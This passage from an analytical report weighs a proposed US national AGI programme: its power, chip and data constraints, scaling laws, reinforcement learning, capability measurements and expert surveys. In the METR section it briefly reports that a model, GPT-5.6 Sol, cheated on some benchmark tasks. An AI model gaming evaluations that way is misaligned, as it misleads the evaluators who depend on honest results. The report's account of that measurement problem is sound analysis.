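Berg and Ho pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants due in 2027. They estimated that enough of these for the programme would cost about $8 billion. At that rate, 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips. But turbines are scarce, and the IEA reports that orders for them rose by 70% in 2025. It also calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to keep the supply reliable as the load varies. An 18.5 GW site would therefore need 24–31 GW of turbines, and a 7.4 GW site about 10–13 GW. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15–27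 GW to data centres worldwide by 2030.

Their other suggestion was to enlarge a site already under way, either Abilene or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants. Reaching 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, which they thought local people would barely notice. Reaching 18.5 GW would take roughly 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's, and the effect would certainly be noticeable to people in Pennsylvania.

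Most data centres would rather use grid power, but getting connected can take years because the grid operator may have to add lines and power plants first. Works in Progress notes that in 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. Developers often avoid the wait by generating power from gas on site, as at least three of the Stargate sites do. SpaceXAI's first Colossus opened in 2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media. The IEA is not convinced that on-site gas is quicker at scale. Only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

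The supply of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to the machines, is another constraint. In 2027, a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the IEA warns that suppliers of transformers and power electronics may struggle to keep up. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China, which is a weakness in a race with China.

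The best reply to all this is that grids have plenty of spare capacity outside a few peak hours. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank) cites a Duke University report that found room for roughly 100 GW of new data centres without new power plants or lines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times to cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. A training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, so a national programme could probably accept these interruptions more easily than a company whose customers expect answers at once. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be cutting their consumption at peak times if it were easy.

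Forecasts of the wider demand differ widely. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, with consumption at AI-focused centres tripling. A constant load of 18.5 GW would use 162 TWh a year, a third of what all data centres used in 2025. Anthropic, which has an interest in faster permits, expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Ostrovsky extends current trends and projects as much as 100 GW for American AI data centres by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast, which averages only 108 GW for all the world's data centres, AI or not. The IEA accounts for the bottlenecks and thinks they have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, so its forecast seems the safer guide to what will get built.

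The IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, warned that investment in data centres was pushing grids towards their limits, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity use will rise by nearly 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. That is a large change for utilities that have had little reason to expand.

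### Chips, memory and Taiwan

Twenty-seven million H100-equivalents is a less startling number now than when Berg and Ho wrote. Epoch AI's Stargate report estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. In late 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If cumulative sales grew at the same rate, manufacturers sold roughly 30 million more during 2026, so the programme would need a little under a year of the world's output.

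Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit how quickly AI chip production can grow. Advanced packaging mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, and without enough of it the processor sits idle. Epoch AI identified both as the constraints on production in 2024, but expected enough expansion for about 100 million H100-equivalents to be available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Memory has since become scarcer, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, so a programme that Congress funded that year would start during the shortage.

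The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced processors and does much of their packaging. It is building factories in Arizona, but Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build, including permits. A three-year programme could not replace Taiwan's output unless construction had begun well before the programme did. Otherwise, it could at best stockpile chips, and only if its leaders knew a crisis was coming.

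The same shortages constrain China, the rival the Commission had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That somewhat weakens the case for a crash programme, since an American effort delayed a year by shortages of turbines or memory might still be well ahead.

### What the Defense Production Act could speed up

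The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes the DX priority rating that the Commission asked for. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and they read it as also allowing the government to requisition power supplies.

The government's power to have its orders filled first would help most with gas turbines, some of which American companies make. Without it, the wait for turbines might last longer than the programme. Utilities would have to wait longer for their own turbines, however, and many need them to meet the same growth in electricity demand. The power would also help with transformers, but the government cannot give orders to foreign factories or to Chinese suppliers of materials.

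The Act could speed up the delivery of equipment for grid connections. But local resistance would remain, and it is already a problem for Stargate. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the site in Michigan.

The Act would do least for the supply of chips. The government could require Nvidia to serve the programme first, but this would only redirect chips that TSMC has already made. It has no such power over factories in Taiwan, or over the South Korean companies that make most high-bandwidth memory. It could lend money to American manufacturers or promise to buy their output, and should probably do so early, because new factories take longer to build than anything else in the plan.

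### Longer waits at larger scales

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of AI computing even if investors remain willing to pay. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a system and using it.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million–1 billion | About 6 months |
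| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors do not know what a much larger system will earn, so they prefer to fund one step, see the returns and decide on the next. As each step takes longer, the decisions come further apart. A company like OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 on the old trend, or about 2035 with Epoch AI's adjustment.

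A government could avoid part of this delay by ordering the power plants, data centres and chip factories at the same time, without waiting for any of them to make money. Epoch AI mentions an AI Manhattan Project as one thing that might shorten the waits. But Congress would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before it had learned anything from the intermediate steps, and the physical work would still take years.

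The evidence since then is mixed. A nine-month doubling means new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Construction has gone faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. When Epoch AI made its argument about lead times, it expected Meta's Hyperion campus to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. It now projects 2028. A year per factor of ten therefore looks too pessimistic for buildings, but that figure has not been tested in the same way for chip factories.

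### The climate and household bills

Critics also object to the pollution from generating this electricity. AI's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions is currently small, since all data centres together produce less than 1%, according to a 2025 IEA report that Ostrovsky cites. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

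The programme would add noticeably to data-centre emissions if it relied on gas. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so running 18.5 GW for a year would emit up to 65 million tonnes, nearly a fifth of the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2035. A programme that pooled existing chips would add much less, since companies would have run most of them anyway.

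AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than this in either direction. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if widely adopted. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect will be larger. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, regard all such effects as deeply uncertain and say that many recent assessments lack rigour.

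Local pollution is better documented. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply near the first Colossus after the company installed its turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. The people running a rushed national programme would be tempted to do the same. They could reduce the harm by fitting the controls and building away from towns, though this would cause some delay.

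The argument about household bills is less settled. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some observers instead blame flawed forecasts by the grid operator. They point to Texas, where data centres have also multiplied but pricing relies less on forecasts and prices rose only in line with the national average.

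Before 2026, most of the evidence suggested that data centres had not raised retail electricity prices. Ostrovsky describes a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centres, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. A utility with spare capacity can spread the fixed cost of its lines and power stations over more sales. Once the spare capacity runs out, the utility has to build more, which adds costs that someone has to pay.

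A national programme on a single site would quickly use up the spare capacity, so the older studies give little reassurance. The government could prevent most of the harm to households by paying for the new plants and lines itself. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the gas plants would cost about $20 billion. Even if the plants and lines together cost several times that, they would add only modestly to a budget of $732 billion. Requisitioning power from existing plants would be faster, but whoever had been using that power would bear the cost.

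## What extra computing power buys in capability

Berg and Ho's budget might buy 10,000 times the computing power that trained GPT-4. According to the best-known scaling law, that would eliminate 76–81% of the prediction error that scaling can remove. But little of that error is left, so total error would fall by only 4–5%. No formula converts that reduction into abilities. Progress since late 2024 has also relied heavily on methods the law does not describe, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

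### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power. This error, called loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 15% would have a loss of 1.90.

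Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
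- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss.
- A, B, α and β are constants, which the researchers estimated from the results.

Training compute, C, is about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter.

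A developer with a fixed C has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two parts of the reducible loss therefore stay in a fixed proportion as compute grows. Solving for N and D shows that N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either back into the formula gives the result that matters for a national effort:

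reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Because α and β are similar, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for every parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests.

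The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula for Epoch AI, using 240 data points recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the original paper recommended about 20. The new constants are consistent with that recommendation.

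### The 10,000-fold example

Both sets of constants give the following results, starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assuming the best balance of size and data:

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10,000 times more compute | 24% | 19% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
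| Total loss at GPT-4's compute | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Total loss at 10,000 times as much | 1.72 | 1.83 |

The percentages come from raising 10,000 to the power of −0.155 for the original constants and −0.178 for the corrected ones. Reducible loss therefore falls to about a quarter of its starting value in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

These figures are extrapolated from models that used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, and the programme's run would be about four million times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their curve bent slightly at larger scales, which the formula does not capture. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that their main results held under three different ways of counting parameters. The predicted rate of improvement is probably more reliable than the predicted level of loss, because the corrected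 E has a standard error of 0.03, about twice the reducible loss that would remain after the programme's run.

### Why both sides cite the formula

The philosopher Toby Ord sees scaling laws as evidence of extremely poor returns from added compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he argues that the graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling make progress look steadier than it is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute.

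That is far more than the 49 or 88 times in the table because Ord was counting the whole loss, while the table counts only the part that compute can remove. OpenAI's 2020 law has no term for irreducible loss (E), and its loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Under the later formula, the removable loss falls faster with compute than under the 2020 law, but most of the loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total.

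Past models give some sense of how steeply the returns diminish. With the corrected constants, the loss falls by about 0.11 between GPT-3 and a balanced model trained with GPT-4's compute, 67 times as much. The next 10,000-fold increase would lower the loss by less than 0.07. Part of the earlier gain came from correcting the balance between data and model size, since GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and developers can make that correction only once.

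Defenders of scaling reply that small drops in loss have brought large gains in ability. For example, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 (about 1%) lower than Gopher's by the corrected formula. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

Small differences in loss can matter because they compound over a long text. A drop of 0.067 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 15% to 16%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the better model would assign the correct text a probability about 10²⁹ times as high as the worse model would. Most tokens are either easy for both models or unpredictable for any model, so much of the improvement probably comes from the few tokens that depend on getting a fact or a step of reasoning right.

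Ord is right about the price, but loss is a poor measure of what the money buys. It is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can differ in arithmetic or chemistry. Abilities that need many correct steps can also seem to appear abruptly when only the whole task is tested, though the improvement in each step may be gradual. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, while one with 99% accuracy per step will finish it in 82%. A programme director could therefore forecast a giant model's loss fairly well and still not know whether it could run a laboratory.

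### The supply of human text

The programme's training run would probably need more usable text than people have written. With the corrected constants, a balanced model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 50 trillion parameters and use about 680 trillion tokens of training data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. It expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

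The formula also implies that a shortage of text would do little damage to this one run. If the programme had only 300 trillion tokens, it could use the same compute to train a model with about 117 trillion parameters. The reducible loss would then fall to 20% of its starting value, compared with 19% if data were unlimited. With only 100 trillion tokens, it would fall to 24%. A shortage would hurt later runs more, because with 300 trillion tokens no increase in model size could bring the reducible loss below about 13% of its starting value.

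An oversized model is also expensive to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text because these are cheaper to run. This practice uses up the supply of text sooner.

Synthetic data, or text generated by models, can extend the supply of training data. It works best where a program can check the result. For example, a developer can generate many solutions to a mathematics problem and train only on the correct ones. The checking adds information that the model did not reliably have. Elsewhere, the developer must rely on human reviewers or another model's judgement. Training repeatedly on unchecked output can make models worse, because each new model copies the previous one's errors and drops unusual material.

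Synthetic data also takes compute to produce. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes 6N. If the same size of model does both and the developer keeps every token, generation adds a third to the compute needed for training. If only one token in ten is good enough to keep, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. A national effort would have more chips, so it could use synthetic data to partly overcome the data limit, but only in subjects where someone can tell good output from bad.

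### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what are now called reasoning models. Their developers add a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can also benefit from more inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model.

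The early gains from reasoning models were large. DeepSeek released an ordinary model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, less than four weeks later. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and R1 scores 139.7. At the pace of non-reasoning models, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about 13 months.

Further gains require large increases in compute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from enabling models to think for longer. Using charts that OpenAI published with o1, he estimates that raising the model's score in a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, and would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning if that were the only method used. One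 reason reinforcement learning scales poorly is that a model may generate thousands of tokens attempting a hard problem and learn only whether its answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

Longer reasoning takes less compute than extra training for the same gain, but the developer must supply that compute again for every answer. A model with about 460 billion parameters, the best size for GPT-4's training compute, would need around 23 seconds on one H100 to write 10,000 tokens, at 40% of the chip's peak speed. Reasoning 100 times longer would take 38 minutes. A developer could easily afford that for an important research problem, but not for every answer from a free chatbot. Training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and writing each new token takes 2N. A model has therefore used as much compute on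 answering as on pretraining once it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. With longer reasoning, it reaches that point after fewer answers.

A national programme would be better placed than most companies to use long reasoning, because it could reserve its chips for a few valuable problems. But more spending could not improve reasoning ability without limit. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first because they had been spending so little on it. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Ord concluded that progress from extra compute would be slower than many people expected.

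That slowdown had not appeared in the main measurements by the middle of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a testing organisation, found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses.

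### How fast capabilities are rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

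The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Those three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and showed no speed-up. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained them for, but there was also less early data to compare with.

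METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. The faster rate is a nearly sevenfold increase each year.

A 50% horizon of 16 hours on the chart means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days, not that it can reliably replace the expert on them. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord summarises his proposal that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If he is right, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

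Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The estimated pace of doubling looks more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the pace changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A plausible systematic error in the human completion times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

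By mid-2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

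METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

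Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but forecasts of AGI usually depend on the extrapolations.

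Both sets of evidence are probably sound. Models have improved very quickly on tasks that a computer can grade, and more slowly on other tasks. A programme aiming at the Commission's standard, which covers every cognitive domain, would need progress on both.

### Separating compute from better methods

Compute and methods have improved together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but comparing particular models helps. Grok 4 used only about a quarter more training compute than Grok 3 and scored almost 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller final training run. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored Meta's Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion and came out eight months earlier. However, small models can learn from the output of large ones, so some of Gemma's performance may come from compute its developers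 used on larger models.

The wider trend fits these examples. The best score on the index rose by 18 points between March 2025 and June 2026. The largest known training runs grew modestly from Grok 3 to Astra, and that growth can explain only a small part of the rise.

Computing power still matters. Developers need it to find better methods, generate training data and run reasoning models, and the companies' total stock of chips grew much faster than their largest training runs did. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, while training compute has grown fivefold a year recently. Together, these gains increase effective compute about fourteenfold a year, with roughly 60% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from training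 compute.

On those figures, a developer that bought no more chips would need almost nine years of better algorithms to match a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If both trends continued, the same increase in effective compute would take about three and a half years. Both estimates leave out most of what reinforcement learning has added. The first also assumes that algorithms would keep improving without more chips for experiments, which is doubtful.

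### "AI scaling myths" two years on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, made the best-known case against relying on scale in their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*. They argued that people had misunderstood what scaling laws predict, that developers were already near the limit of high-quality data, and that the industry was under strong pressure to make models smaller. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

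Neither scaling laws nor any other formula can yet predict which abilities a larger model will have. But overall ability has been more regular, and the index that measures it has stayed close to a straight line since reasoning models appeared.

The essay's claim that training data was running out was premature, at least in terms of quantity. Llama 3.1, released a month later, used about 16 trillion tokens, around a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock. But the worry was reasonable, because the best text is only part of that stock and developers have since turned to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

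They were largely right about smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, scores 10 points higher than the original GPT-4. But companies have also kept training very large models, such as Astra.

Nobody has tested the prediction about AGI, because the leading companies stopped relying on scaling alone within months of the essay. The closest test was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI's last major model without built-in reasoning. It scored 11 points more than GPT-4, after nearly two years and a very large increase in compute, but 5 points less than o1, which had come out two months earlier. Scaling alone was still improving models, though slowly and at great expense, and adding new training methods worked much better.

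Arguments about a national effort often fail to distinguish between scaling up pretraining and developing new methods. A programme that also developed new methods might still succeed even if bigger pretraining runs bring diminishing returns. Companies made rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 without anything like the single enormous run that Berg and Ho describe, so that progress does not show that such a run would produce AGI. To repeat the companies' success, a national programme would have to spend much of its computing power on experiments, and Congress would have to fund the chips without knowing what the experiments would find.

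## Whether language models lack something that scaling cannot supply

The survey that critics of scaling cite most is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, and 76% of those who answered the question on scaling thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. If they are right, a national effort built around one giant training run could get all the chips and power it needs and still fail. But the survey dates from March 2025, and some of the arguments behind it have since weakened. In late 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for decades, which is very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot produce new ideas. Other objections are still strong, especially the one about how much data models need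 to learn.

### What the survey measured

AAAI ran the survey alongside a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot), so the 76% is probably a share of a group much smaller than 475. If a similar share of respondents answered the questions on AGI, about 110 to 200 people gave the answer that critics quote.

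The question's wording further limits the result. Respondents judged whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, with no deadline. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that AGI has no formal definition, and Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* shows how widely the informal definitions differ. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft would accept one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

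The phrase "current approaches" is just as vague. Reasoning models were only a few months old, so someone who expected bigger pretraining runs to fail and reinforcement learning to succeed could have answered either way. Someone who puts the chance of success at 20% would presumably call it "unlikely", but a 20% chance of AGI might justify a large programme.

Journalists and campaigners have often made the finding sound more specific than it is. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a verdict on large language models, although the question covered every current approach. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) cited another figure from the survey, that 84% considered neural networks "insufficient to achieve AGI", which does not mean they considered them unnecessary. AAAI found that 61.8% of respondents thought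 a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Many of them seem to have wanted to supplement neural networks rather than abandon them.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a later panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked experts about the pace of progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that they gave 23% to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks or less. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, and the remaining 49% to something in between. The experts were judging which scenario would match reality best, so these figures are not ordinary probabilities. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, a world that falls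 well short of the rapid scenario could still resemble it more than the other two. A second criticism is that the experts may have been predicting how many panel members would choose each scenario in December 2030. Even so, they evidently did not regard very fast progress as a remote possibility.

Neither group of experts identified which missing ability would stand in the way. Claims about specific abilities come from individual arguments, which differ a good deal in quality.

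### Learning from little experience

People learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The ratio is similar for driving. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the writer recalls needing 50 supervised hours for a Florida driving licence, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars, which do not run on language models, have covered more than 200 million miles. The cars needed fewer miles than that to learn, since much of the total comes from ordinary passenger service, but the gap is still very large.

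Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared them with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. The student memorises every technique and wins contests, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented friend who practised for 100 hours. Developers train models similarly when they apply reinforcement learning to thousands of problems resembling the tests used to evaluate them. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, though with much bigger computers.

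Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is what language models learn from. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next. It does not act on the prediction, see what happens and correct itself, as an animal would. Defenders of scaling often quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that systems using raw data and computing power keep beating systems built on human insight. Scientific American cites his example of early chess programs, in which those trained on human strategies did worse than those fed lots of game data, and reports that many researchers think the essay overstates its case. Sutton thinks the lesson also counts against language models because they depend on human writing, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

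Chinese researchers have made similar criticisms. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants AI research to aim for the intelligence of a crow rather than a parrot, with "small data for big tasks". A parrot needs many repetitions to copy speech it does not understand, while a crow can work out from a little observation that passing cars will crack a nut dropped on the road. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas et al., 2025) found related doubts among other prominent Chinese scientists. These doubts matter for an American programme meant to beat China, because if Chinese laboratories pursued several methods and the programme only one, the United States could build the larger model and still reach AGI after China.

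There are good replies to this argument. A learner driver has already spent 16 years seeing roads, judging distances and moving around, with a brain that evolution had prepared for it, so the 50 hours leave out most of the training. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may simply be better at learning what matters in the human world, and that this ability would not help an AI predict how a protein folds. A developer also has to pay to train a model only once, because every copy has the same skills. And a language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

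None of this removes the gap in efficiency, so Sutskever's and Sutton's argument still holds. As with synthetic data, the problem is smallest where a computer can check the answers. A programme with enough chips can make up for slow learning in mathematics, but not in diplomacy or managing a large project, where there are few examples to learn from and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

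### Learning after deployment

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model can use the text it is given but begins each job with the same parameters. According to The Decoder, the shortcomings that AAAI's panel identified include an inability to learn continuously, difficulty with long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory of past events like the one people have. In most jobs, people become useful by picking up things that nobody wrote down, such as which instrument gives unreliable readings on humid days. A model that cannot do this might not become more useful with experience, however capable it is at the start.

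The obvious remedy would be to keep training the model while it works, but new training tends to damage earlier skills because it changes the same parameters that store the network's old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual training would also make the model less safe, since a model that changed every day could develop undesirable behavior after its developer had finished testing it.

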